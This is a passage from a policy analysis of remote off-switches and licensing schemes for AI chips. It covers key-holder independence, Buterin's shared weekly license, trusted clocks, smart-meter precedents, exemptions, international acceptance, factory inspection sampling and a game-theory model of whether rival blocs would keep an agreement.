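Putting the keys under different legal systems would help key holders act independently. Both of ICANN's facilities are in the United States, so one government could order both to close. Davies's RIPE Labs article, *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, considers adding sites elsewhere. More sites might make ceremonies easier to hold, but they would raise costs and add places to defend. Each site would also stand idle for longer, giving intruders more time. For chips, some of these drawbacks are unavoidable, since a government whose key is held in another country has to trust that country.

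It is easier to arrange for key holders to use devices from different suppliers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two makers could each supply two holders and a third could supply the last. A flaw in one maker's devices could then expose or disable at most two keys. Some holders might have to accept a device with a lower security rating, which is probably a reasonable tradeoff. The software that decides which licenses to sign also needs to come from different suppliers.

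Separate information is harder to get, because few governments can investigate a foreign data center by themselves. Each government could still write down its assessment before seeing the others', and state which informants or measurements it had relied on. A government might refuse to name a source in order to protect it, but the others would then at least know that they could not tell whether two reports came from the same person.

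Public logs would reveal when key holders were not acting independently. ICANN publishes its ceremony scripts and audit logs (IANA, *DNSSEC Information*), and outside auditors check its work. A log of chip licenses could record which holders signed each week and when. Two independent holders who each fail 5 percent of the time should both fail in the same week about once in eight years. If they act as one in 20 percent of cases, they should both fail about every year and a half, so a decade of records would give a fair indication of whether they were independent. An unspoken agreement to sign everything would be harder to detect. A blackmailer could also use a log that named individual officials to choose targets.

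Rehearsals should include failures that people prefer not to think about, such as missing key holders. ICANN's rules already allowed a ceremony with fewer holders than usual, but Davies admits that nobody had properly defined when to use that option. Governments could agree in advance how many missing holders justify an emergency procedure, who may act for them and on what date that permission ends. A drill could then check that the substitute's access had ended, since at Ronin it had not.

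The group also has to be able to replace a holder that somebody has bribed, infiltrated or conquered. ICANN has practice with ordinary replacements, as only four of its 21 positions still have the person who took them in 2010. Removing a holder without its consent is harder, and the rules must allow the others to do it. With a threshold signature, the remaining holders could do this by replacing their own shares, which would make the expelled government's share useless.

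## Whether a stop should single out particular chips

Measures like these make it harder for key holders to act together against somebody. Designers could also give them less reason to try by building chips that can only be stopped all at once. A selective stop can halt particular chips, or those of particular owners or countries, while an all-or-nothing stop halts every covered chip. Either kind can work with any signature rule, so designers can choose a stop's scope separately from the number of signatures it requires.

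### One set of signatures for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an all-or-nothing stop in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on technologies that favor defense over attack. He would rather rely on legal liability for the harm AI causes, and offers the hardware scheme in case liability proves too weak. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it gets signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of which must have no military affiliation. The signatures would not name any device, so the set that keeps one machine running would work for all the others.

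Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. The covered chips would stop completely. The remaining computing power would come from consumer devices and other hardware outside the scheme. He leaves these out to avoid putting kill switches in laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries. He calls the scheme a stopgap, because a computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

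Buterin writes the signature rule as "3/3", meaning all three bodies must sign. Any one of them could therefore pause the world's industrial AI by refusing, and the other two couldn't restart it. If each body failed to sign in 5 percent of weeks, an illustrative rate, a 3-of-3 rule would cause a groundless pause in 14.3 percent of weeks, or about every seven weeks. To keep groundless pauses to one in twenty years, each body could fail to sign in only one week in sixty years. But an all-or-nothing stop doesn't require unanimity, and a 2-of-3 rule would cut groundless pauses to about one every two and a half years.

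The scheme needs few signatures. Three bodies signing once a week would produce 156 a year, whereas Petrie's inputs imply two billion licenses a day. Officials could meet, discuss whether the coming week looked safe, and sign by hand. They also wouldn't need a register of who owns which chip.

### Why nobody can aim it

In the earlier example of five blocs with a million chips each, a 3-of-5 rule let the United States, the European Union and India stop the two million chips in China and ASEAN while their own three million kept running. A shared license removes this power because the same license works on every chip. It would also be hard to withhold from the other two blocs, since three signatures come to about 200 bytes, short enough to read out over the telephone. To stop the two million foreign chips, the three blocs would have to stop signing, which would stop their own three million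 too.

The same obstacle would restrain a government that held the only key. The United States could not shut down India's data centers in a trade dispute without also shutting down its own. This answers much of Castro's objection to a unilateral American switch without giving any other government a key.

The protection fails, however, if the signers can hand out licenses in secret. Three friendly governments could announce a pause, sign anyway, and pass the license only to their own data centers, hoping nobody leaked it. Buterin mentions an optional feature that would prevent this. The chip could require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, where anyone could copy them. But the people who run the ledger would then in effect be key holders too, because they could stop the chips by keeping the signatures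 off it.

Buterin also wants to make exemptions difficult. Militaries are, in Buterin's view, the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and a government that regulates AI will usually exempt its own. A law that orders companies to shut down can acquire such exceptions one by one, whereas a lock that accepts the same signatures everywhere has no place to put them. (A military could still buy chips without the lock, which is why Buterin would add random inspections.)

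A worldwide pause would harm some countries more than others, though. A country with few AI chips would lose little, and one that has fallen behind might welcome the pause. The three international bodies would have no chips of their own, so the harm from a pause would restrain them less than it would restrain governments.

### What it cannot do

A smuggled chip would run on the same public license as a legally sold one, so an all-or-nothing stop would not help enforce export controls, which were the reason for most of the American proposals. Buterin accepts this because he would rather limit everyone equally, whereas he sees export controls as assuming that one side is trustworthy and the other is not.

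The more serious loss is that key holders couldn't halt one dangerous data center. If a laboratory in Texas began a reckless training run and refused to end it, the key holders would have to stop every covered chip in the world or none. Most governments would hesitate for a long time before stopping them all, and the run would continue in the meantime. Someone could cut the power to a building in Texas, but that would be harder in a country that protected the laboratory.

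Al Ramiah and colleagues also call their system a pause button, but it is selective, because regulators would decide each operator's renewal separately. They could pause one company, or everyone by refusing all renewals. Any selective system can be used to stop everyone, but an all-or-nothing system can't be used to stop just one company, so choosing a shared license means giving up that power.

### How a chip can tell which week it is

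A license for a single nonce, a random number the chip has just generated, doesn't require a clock, because any signature on that number must be recent. The nonce also makes the license selective. The signature works only on that chip, so the signer can always withhold a license from a particular chip. Signing a million nonces in one batch would save work, but whoever compiled the batch could still omit some.

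A shared license has to name the period it covers, such as week 40, and each chip needs a reliable way to check whether it is week 40. Otherwise, a chip's owner could reuse the same license every week.

One defense is to have the chip burn a tiny fuse for each weekly license it uses, so that no license works twice. Petrie estimates that 2,000 fuse bits would cover daily licenses for five years, so weekly ones would need about 260. But this doesn't prevent hoarding, since anyone can keep copies of the public licenses. A chip that spent a year in a warehouse could keep running through a one-year pause by using the 52 licenses it had never used.

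To reject those old licenses, the chip has to know the date. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023), a document from the internet's main standards organization on how devices prove their condition to one another, describes three ways to establish that a message is recent:

- Both sides have trustworthy clocks. In many secure processors, however, the only clock is outside the protected area, so the processor can't trust it.
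- One side sends a nonce and the other signs it.
- A distributor regularly sends everybody a new label for the current period, called an epoch ID.

Epoch IDs seem suited to a shared license, but they are vulnerable to delay. *Epoch Markers*, an October 2025 draft (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2025), defines signals of this kind, which it compares to time ticks, so that devices can agree on the current period without their own clocks. The IETF warns that an attacker who tampers with epoch IDs could hold devices in one period forever, "effectively freezing time". Authenticating the messages prevents forgery but doesn't stop an attacker from delaying them. With chip licenses, the likely attacker is the owner, who carries every message to the chip and profits from delivering them late.

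The remaining option is a protected clock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes accurate timekeeping among the requirements for FlexHEG devices. A clock that keeps time while the chip is switched off needs a battery, and when the battery dies, a trusted party has to set the clock again. The obvious method is for the chip to send a nonce and for that party to reply with the signed time. But that party could refuse to answer one country's chips, which would make the stop selective after all. Letting any of several independent time services reset a clock would reduce this danger, but it would also give a thief more keys to steal.

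### Two licenses on one chip

A chip could also require both kinds of license, each with its own signature rule. In the five-bloc example, the license for an individual chip might require only one bloc's signature, while the shared weekly license might require three.

No coalition could then single out China, because China would sign for Chinese chips. A smuggler without a government sponsor would still be cut off. Any three blocs could pause everyone's chips, including their own, by withholding the weekly license. Unlike any single license, this arrangement makes it hard to stop only a rival's chips while keeping a general stop fairly easy.

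It would still have to stop everything to stop a dangerous project that one of the five governments protected. It also has the burdens of both systems, because the chip needs a protected clock and the governments need a signing service that can handle individual chips.

### Electricity meters with a remote switch

Some stops will be mistakes or attacks, whatever their scope. Electricity companies had to consider this before AI developers did. In 2010 Britain planned to replace its 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart ones that suppliers could switch off remotely, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a blog post announcing a paper of the same name. Suppliers wanted to move customers who didn't pay onto prepayment tariffs without a court order for each one.

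An off-switch designed to stop one device at a time can still be used to stop all of them. Anderson and Fuloria (2010), two Cambridge computer scientists, warned that remote off-switches in electricity meters created a new national weakness. The supplier would send its order to one meter at a time, but an attacker who took over the central control system could send it to every meter. The attacker could then change the meters' keys so that the supplier couldn't turn them back on, and millions of homes might be without power for days or weeks.

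Anderson and Fuloria discuss several remedies, though they did not test any. One is shared control over switching back on. Each meter could hold the public keys of all six large British suppliers. If thieves stole one company's key, its customers could then sign up with another, which would take over their meters. But a thief with the second company's key could use the same procedure to take over the first company's meters, so a takeover should need two companies, or a company and the regulator.

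The regulator could also keep its key in equipment that normally allows only a few thousand takeovers a day. This rate limit would slow both an attack and the recovery from it. At 5,000 a day, moving a company's four million customers to another supplier would take 800 days, so somebody would need the authority to lift the limit in an emergency.

Another remedy is a backup key that overrides the ordinary one. It might sit in a bank vault until the regulator persuades a court to release it. A backup key works well against a thief who has copied the ordinary key, but less well against an attacker who has taken a job at the company.

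The remaining remedies are built into the meter, which could give customers fourteen days' notice before moving them to prepayment, so that a mass attack would become obvious before it took effect. Many prepayment meters also let customers who run out of credit press a button for about 20 more kilowatt-hours, roughly two days' electricity for a typical British home. Anderson and Fuloria reject an unlimited emergency "on" switch, because people would use it to avoid paying.

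### Rate limits and reserves for chips

Backup keys and reserves would suit chips fairly well. A chip could hold a reserve of three days of computing, which its owner could release once a year without anyone's consent. That would keep a hospital running over a weekend while its lawyers or engineers sorted out a mistake. A smuggler would gain less than 1 percent of a year's use, but a dangerous AI system would also get three more days.

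Rate limits are harder to apply to licensing than to a stop command. With a stop command, the device that holds the key could be set to sign no more than 1,000 stops a day. Under licensing, a stop needs no signature, so a limit on signatures would only restrict how fast chips can start. The signing service would instead have to renew the license of every chip on its list automatically and accept no more than 1,000 removals a day. An official could get around this by unplugging the service, but that would stop every chip on the list, including any the official wanted to spare.

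The right limit also depends on the target. At 1,000 removals a day, stopping a data center with 100,000 chips would take more than three months. A limit high enough to stop it in one day would also let officials shut down, just as quickly, every chip in a country that owned 100,000.

Petrie's suggestion of separate keys for different batches of chips would allow another kind of limit. If each batch went to one country, key holders could use the keys to punish particular countries. But if the manufacturer used ten keys and mixed the chips at random in every shipment, withholding the licenses for three keys would stop about 30 percent of everybody's chips. In a shipment of 10,000, the share would rarely be off by more than a percentage point. Key holders could then reduce computing in steps without singling anyone out, at least until owners began trading chips to collect the batches that still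 worked.

### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

Anderson and Fuloria would rather raise the price of electricity during a shortage than cut anyone off. A household might pay 150 pence per kilowatt-hour instead of 15 for two hours, and could decide which appliances were worth running at that price. Slowing a chip down has a similar advantage, because its owner can use the remaining capacity for whatever matters most.

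Ma, Forzani and colleagues measured how well this might work on their simulated A100. A language model answers in two phases. It reads the prompt all at once, which mostly requires arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which mostly requires fetching data from memory. The two phases respond to different restrictions:

| Restriction on the chip | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing |
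|---|---|---|
| Shared cache at one eighth of its capacity | 80% | 3% |
| Shared cache with eight times the delay | 3% | 80% |
| Shared cache answering at one eighth of its rate | 66% | 19% |
| Local memory with one eighth of its access ports | 63% | 17% |

A chip would thus need at least two restrictions to slow both phases severely. While the model was reading, the slowest restriction needed about 80,000 clock cycles to take effect, or 57 microseconds at the A100's speed. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.) The chip would therefore add almost no delay, and any wait would come from the people or systems that decide to slow it.

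The restrictions also affect some kinds of work more than others. Ma and colleagues ran six other programs, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics, and these generally slowed down far less than the language model. One physics simulation was an exception because it relies on the same local memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. A throttle could therefore target language models regardless of who owns them. It might spare a hospital's image processing but would still slow an assistant that reads its medical records.

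Throttling would probably be too weak for Buterin's purpose. Slowing every covered chip by 80 percent would leave a fifth of the computing power, and Buterin wants to leave a tenth at most. Combining restrictions might not be enough, because most pairs that Ma and colleagues tried slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest, although a few reinforced each other. The team measured only how fast the chip ran finished models, not how fast it trained them.

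The key holders could still respond to lesser alarms by slowing every covered chip instead of stopping them all. A shared weekly license, for example, might carry a number from one to eight that sets the chips' speed. A mistaken slowdown would do much less damage than a mistaken stop, so key holders could act on weaker evidence. But they might also order slowdowns for less serious reasons, such as high electricity prices.

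### Exemptions for hospitals

An all-or-nothing stop that shut down hospitals, emergency dispatchers and water companies could kill people, so there would be great pressure to exempt them. Every exemption either lets somebody choose whose chips keep running or leaves some computing available to everyone, including the people the stop is meant to restrain.

| Exemption | Who chooses what keeps running | What could go wrong |
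|---|---|---|
| Permanent licenses for listed hospitals | Whoever keeps the list | Exempt chips end up doing other work |
| Temporary licenses on request | Whoever judges the requests | Help comes too late, or only to friends |
| Approved kinds of work on any chip | Whoever approves the work | Owners disguise forbidden work |
| A few days' reserve in every chip | Nobody | Dangerous systems get the same reserve |
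| Hardware that the scheme doesn't cover | Nobody, once the scheme has defined it | Uncovered hardware improves every year |

A list of exempt owners undoes most of what Buterin wanted. A system that can exempt hospitals can also exempt military bases, and the governments that write the list will be tempted to add their own bases. They could also punish a rival by leaving its hospitals off the list.

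Even an honestly compiled list of exemptions could leave a lot of computing power available. If the scheme covered ten million chips and exempted 2 percent, 200,000 would keep running, enough for a very large training project if somebody gathered them in one place. The exempted 2 percent would already exceed the 1 percent that Buterin's strictest target allows for all computing still running worldwide, including consumer devices and old chips.

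Anderson and Fuloria point out that when a power cut spares a doctor's surgery or a police station, homes on the same supply line also keep their power. Similarly, a hospital that rents computing from a cloud company shares machines with other customers. Exempting the whole company from a stop would exempt everyone who rents from it, so the company would have to set aside particular chips for hospitals, and inspectors would have to check what ran on them.

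If a stop exempts certain kinds of work, nobody has to decide which owners may keep their chips running, since any owner could run an approved medical program. But the device then has to detect what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could examine the chip's memory, network traffic or power use, and do so locally so that confidential data never leaves the machine. They also want false alarms to be rare. During a pause, a false alarm would be as bad for a hospital as having no exemption.

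Granting temporary licenses on request requires a way to sign licenses for individual chips. If the chips accept such licenses, governments could use them selectively at any time, even if they promise to do so only for hospitals. A hardware limit could help, such as having each chip accept individual licenses for at most ten days a year. That would keep a hospital going while it moved its work elsewhere, but would be of little use to an army that wanted to train models throughout a two-year pause.

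The simplest protection is for hospitals not to depend on covered chips for anything urgent. They already keep diesel generators for power cuts, and they could also keep enough ordinary computers to run their essential systems at reduced speed. This would cost money and need regular testing, but no official would have to decide which hospitals to exempt from a stop.

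## Whether governments and buyers would accept such chips

Backup computers would make a stop less harmful to hospitals, but such safeguards matter only if countries and companies agree to use the chips. In the 2026 review, Ansari judged that the main objection to remote disablement is political, not technical, because whoever held the authority would have a single point of leverage over everyone else. Other countries would therefore reject any design that puts enforcement in one state's hands, however good the technology.

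Ansari draws a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work with the consent of member states and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. An American off-switch would go much further.

Ansari's prediction is plausible but untested. The review does not analyze who would support or oppose each mechanism, or on what terms they might agree, and its ratings are one author's reading of the literature. No company has sold an AI chip with an acknowledged government off-switch, so there is no direct evidence either. Governments and buyers have so far reacted only to rumored switches, tracking and export controls. Their interests also differ, since a rival power worries about its military and economic position, an ally about depending on Washington, and a company about whether it can serve its customers.

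### China and the suspected switch

On July 31, 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with American export rules. According to Tang's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for the claim that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control.

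The summons is the clearest reaction so far to an off-switch specifically. The US had lifted its block on the H20 about two weeks earlier, so the regulator was objecting to a chip that China was free to buy. But Beijing was also trying to build up its own chip industry, and a security complaint is a convenient way to steer buyers toward domestic suppliers. The summons alone can't show whether security or support for domestic chipmakers mattered more.

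China's treatment of the H200, a much more powerful chip, suggests that industrial policy mattered a good deal. After President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales, Chinese officials considered making companies buy a set proportion of domestic chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). This requirement would help Chinese chipmakers but would not guard against a backdoor in the H200.

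By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes the lack of approval to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on US technology. Officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should mainly use Chinese processors to run finished models. NVIDIA said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. By then China had refused most deliveries, according to a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA (2026).

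If companies follow this policy, an American shutdown of their NVIDIA chips would interrupt training but leave many existing services running. Beijing would therefore be less exposed to an off-switch, even without holding a key to it.

Chinese companies are much keener on the chips than their government is. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker NVIDIA card that export rules allow. The regulator's suspicions evidently did not put them off. They might pay much less for a chip with a known switch, though, and the switch would be meant to cut off buyers who got their chips through unofficial channels.

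### Huawei's gains

Chinese suppliers are replacing NVIDIA quickly. The research company IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap*. NVIDIA supplied 678,000 of them, or 34 percent. Huawei supplied 572,000, or 28 percent, up from just over 300,000 in the same months of 2025. Four other Chinese companies together supplied 19 percent.

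Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* gives NVIDIA's share for the whole of 2025 as 55 percent but warns against comparing a full year with half a year. IDC's growth rates allow a fairer comparison. They imply that NVIDIA shipped about 1.2 million of 1.9 million accelerators in the first half of 2025, so its share fell from a little over 60 percent to 34 percent in a year. (These figures count chips, not computing power, and Chinese chips still can't match the H200.)

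Baptista and Pan name two causes, American export controls and Beijing's support for domestic suppliers. Fear of a switch may have contributed to Beijing's policy, but the figures don't isolate its effect. They do show how fast a large country with a chip industry and a determined government can change suppliers. Even if every NVIDIA chip shipped to China in early 2026 had contained an American off-switch, the switches would have covered only about a third of the country's new accelerators.

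Governments that want off-switches therefore have limited time to persuade others. Ansari estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for governments to impose such mechanisms until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. Developing and deploying an off-switch would take five and a half to eight years, so work begun in April 2026, when the review appeared, would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. A few years of negotiation about who holds the keys could delay deployment until governments can no longer impose the mechanism.

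### Countries that import their chips

Most countries cannot replace NVIDIA with a company of their own, so they may have to accept terms they dislike. The nearest thing Europe has had to a public debate about off-switches was over rumors that the F-35, a fighter jet many American allies fly, contained a secret kill switch. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, explains that it has none, but that the aircraft depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that the United States could withhold. Kellerman thinks that a power to track and disable AI chips would give Washington enormous control, and that Europe's desire for "digital sovereignty" would grow.

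Europe has had little success in acting on that desire. The European Union set out to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 percent by 2030, but Kellerman cites an estimate that it will reach only 11.7 percent. Europe would struggle to produce its own alternative to NVIDIA, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Europe could bargain for a key by threatening to withhold its cooperation.

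In India, Sharma also treats remote control as a matter of sovereignty, giving the example of a defense system that fails in action because export rules require the chipmaker to switch off its processors. Sharma is a newspaper columnist and Kellerman is an essayist, so their views show that the issue is debated but don't establish what either government would sign.

Countries that import AI chips can already lose their supply without an off-switch. In November 2026, after new American export rules took effect, NVIDIA told manufacturers to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarized by the Greek outlet Dnews. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

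A government in one of those countries might decide that an off-switch would change little because the country already depends on Washington. But a halt in deliveries doesn't affect the chips the country already has, and the government may not want a country that acts so abruptly to be able to turn those off too.

### Satellites without American parts

A dispute over satellites suggests how foreign suppliers might respond. In 1998 Congress placed commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Todd Tiahrt, who voted for the measure as a congressman, wrote in Townhall that foreign manufacturers developed a supply chain without American components and advertised "ITAR-free" satellites. The Defense and State Departments eventually concluded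 that the rules were harming American industry and national security, but Congress took nearly 15 years to reform them.

Tiahrt was arguing against the chip bills now in Congress, including the Chip Security Act, and gave no figures for lost satellite sales. Still, the precedent makes it plausible that a competitor would advertise "switch-free" chips.

The comparison with satellites is imperfect. ITAR restricted sales and transfers, but it didn't let anyone turn off a satellite in orbit. Buyers might react more strongly to an off-switch because it could disable equipment they have already paid for. On the other hand, the satellite rules offered foreign customers nothing in return, whereas an off-switch might let some of them buy chips they otherwise couldn't. Rival chips without a switch might also take years to appear outside China.

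### Companies that buy computing

NVIDIA's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest current test of what commercial buyers will tolerate. Most of the first 100,000 chips running it presumably had it installed voluntarily, because NVIDIA had not yet required foreign neoclouds to use it. But that number is small compared with NVIDIA's sales, as the company shipped more than six times as many accelerators to China alone in half a year.

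Customers also install and manage the software themselves, as Jacobs notes, and they know it cannot turn a chip off. An off-switch would remove that reassurance. Even monitoring raises practical questions for European cloud companies, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). NVIDIA has not said when the monitoring requirement will apply or exactly how it will check locations. It is too early to tell whether any customer will change suppliers to avoid it.

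Buyers are in a weak position to refuse such chips, at least until supply catches up with demand, because a company with a waiting list can impose conditions its customers dislike. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new American rules on foreign data centers could cut NVIDIA's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, replied that total revenue would not suffer because so many other customers were waiting for chips.

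Companies might also accept terms that would not satisfy a government. A cloud provider could accept an off-switch in return for a lower price, six-month licenses and compensation for any wrongful shutdown. Compensation would be of little use to a defense ministry that had lost its computing power in a crisis.

### Whether a key of their own would be enough

Ansari rates remote disablement as a strong fit for agreements between two countries because it gives them leverage after the sale, but doubts that they would accept it unless both share the authority. Giving other governments a key would meet that political objection. However, an ally would gain real protection only under a rule that let its own signature keep its chips running. Commercial buyers would gain less, because their own government might cut them off.

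Holding a key would give a rival government little protection if the chip contained a hidden way around the signing rule. China suspected the H20 of having such a backdoor, and the United States is just as suspicious of Chinese chips. A rule that American procurement officials proposed in February 2026 would stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, or two Chinese memory companies. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* traces the ban to Congress's concern about hardware backdoors and malicious code.

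Aarne and Petrie argue that governments would need to trust how FlexHEG devices are designed and made, as well as who holds the keys. They could review an existing security chip, perhaps an open-source one, but most commercial designs would need work because their makers are in a hurry and do not expect attacks by foreign states. Alternatively, experts from rival countries could design a new chip together and justify every choice to one another, which would make it harder to insert a deliberate weakness. Mathematical methods can help verify a processor's logic but are much less useful for physical defenses, so the tamper-proof enclosure is the part most likely to need a new joint design.

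If the rivals couldn't work together, they could duplicate the sensitive parts. Each device would have two guarantee processors (the components that check and enforce the rules), one from each bloc, and would lock if their outputs differed. It could also have two enclosures, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it believed the blocs would not conspire.

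Requiring both processors to agree before a computation runs would stop either bloc from secretly permitting a forbidden one. But either bloc could still lock every device by building its processor to give a wrong answer on a chosen date. In effect, the hardware would follow a 2-of-2 rule whatever the official signing rule was. A third processor and a majority vote would fix this if the blocs could find another maker they both trusted. The American procurement rule would also stop federal agencies from buying a device whose Chinese processor came from SMIC.

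Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make the enclosures hard to break. They advise against doing the same with the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

### Catching altered chips at the factory

A trusted design doesn't help if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing inspectors from each major bloc at every production site and locking manufacturing machines so that they can produce only the approved guarantee processor. Outside laboratories would test every one of these processors, with each processor assigned to a laboratory at random. Customers would also receive randomly selected finished devices, so that nobody who had sabotaged a batch could arrange to buy it.

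As a last check, inspectors would take about one finished device in 1,000 for much more thorough testing, including detailed imaging of some chips to compare them with the design. If the inspectors pick each device with probability p, and a batch contains n altered ones, the chance of picking at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, each altered device has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping. The chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of catching the batch. (Aarne and Petrie give the right formula and result, but their footnote mistakenly describes the formula as the chance that inspectors pick none.)

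| Altered devices | Chance that inspectors pick at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Sampling is therefore a good defense against a government that wants tens of thousands of altered chips for a secret training project, but not against someone who needs only a few. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 altered devices, inspectors would have to test about 3 percent of production, or 30,000 out of every million.

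The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize an altered device whenever they test one. If they did so only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices would fall from 63 to 39 percent. Sampling can't reveal a weakness that the designers built into every chip, because each device would match the approved design.

Checks would extend beyond the factory. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to keep a register of chips, data centers, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, make random visits to each, and use their intelligence agencies to look for secret facilities. China and the United States would have to admit each other's inspectors to their chip factories. A government that objects to a foreign switch on sovereignty grounds may also object to foreign inspectors.

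### Whether rivals would keep the agreement

If rivals did accept all this, one of them might later break the agreement to get ahead in AI. Aarne and Petrie built a simple game-theory model to see when that would be tempting. Two blocs have agreed to limit dangerous AI development. Either can secretly break the agreement, and once the other finds out, both race without restrictions. The model needs four values:

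- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc.
- Winning the race is worth W.
- Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both blocs, which happens in a race with probability d.
- If there is no catastrophe, the bloc that broke the agreement wins with probability q.

Breaking the agreement is therefore worth W × (1 − d) × q on average, and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1.

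In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. They chose 10 percent partly because of a 2023 survey in which the median of 2,778 machine learning researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The researchers' answers allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate, so the risk in an uncontrolled race should be higher. With these values, the agreement is stable if q is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent. A bloc would need almost three-to-one odds of winning before breaking the agreement was worthwhile, and Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make such good odds very unlikely.

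The result depends heavily on how much each bloc wants to win:

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Agreement is stable if the bloc that breaks it wins with a chance below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | More than 33% | Any chance |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

Aarne and Petrie say that W would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. For example, a state that expected to have a fifth of the world's resources under the agreement, and all of them if it won the race, would value winning five times as much as the agreement, so its W would be 5. Such a state would break the agreement even if it thought it had a three-in-four chance of losing. Their more hopeful conclusion assumes that governments care much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more.

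A government deciding whether to join makes a similar calculation. If the leading bloc had an 80 percent chance of winning, a race would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. The other bloc would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08, such as a larger share of the chips.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several limits of the model. It treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction, although most governments would surely prefer defeat. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74 to 68 percent. The model also treats every violation as a complete break, whereas real governments would argue about a refused inspection or a suspicious building. And it implies that if a race is dangerous enough, no lead could tempt a bloc to start one. They call this unrealistic because a bloc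 with a huge lead could slow down and make its own development safer.

The model has only two players, so it also doesn't cover buyers such as an Indian cloud company or a European health service that need chips from one of the blocs.

It does give a reason for rivals to prefer shared inspection to a shared off-switch. Under an agreement that only verifies what each side is doing, a bloc that catches the other cheating can immediately use its own chips without limits, so the cheater gains little. Hardware that enforces the rules would hold an honest bloc back for longer if its rival had secretly found a way around them. If that delay raised the cheater's chance of winning from 60 to 90 percent, the value of cheating in the main example would rise from 0.81 to about 1.2, and the agreement would no longer be stable. But verification alone leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted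 chips, so the race could be very fast if the agreement collapsed.
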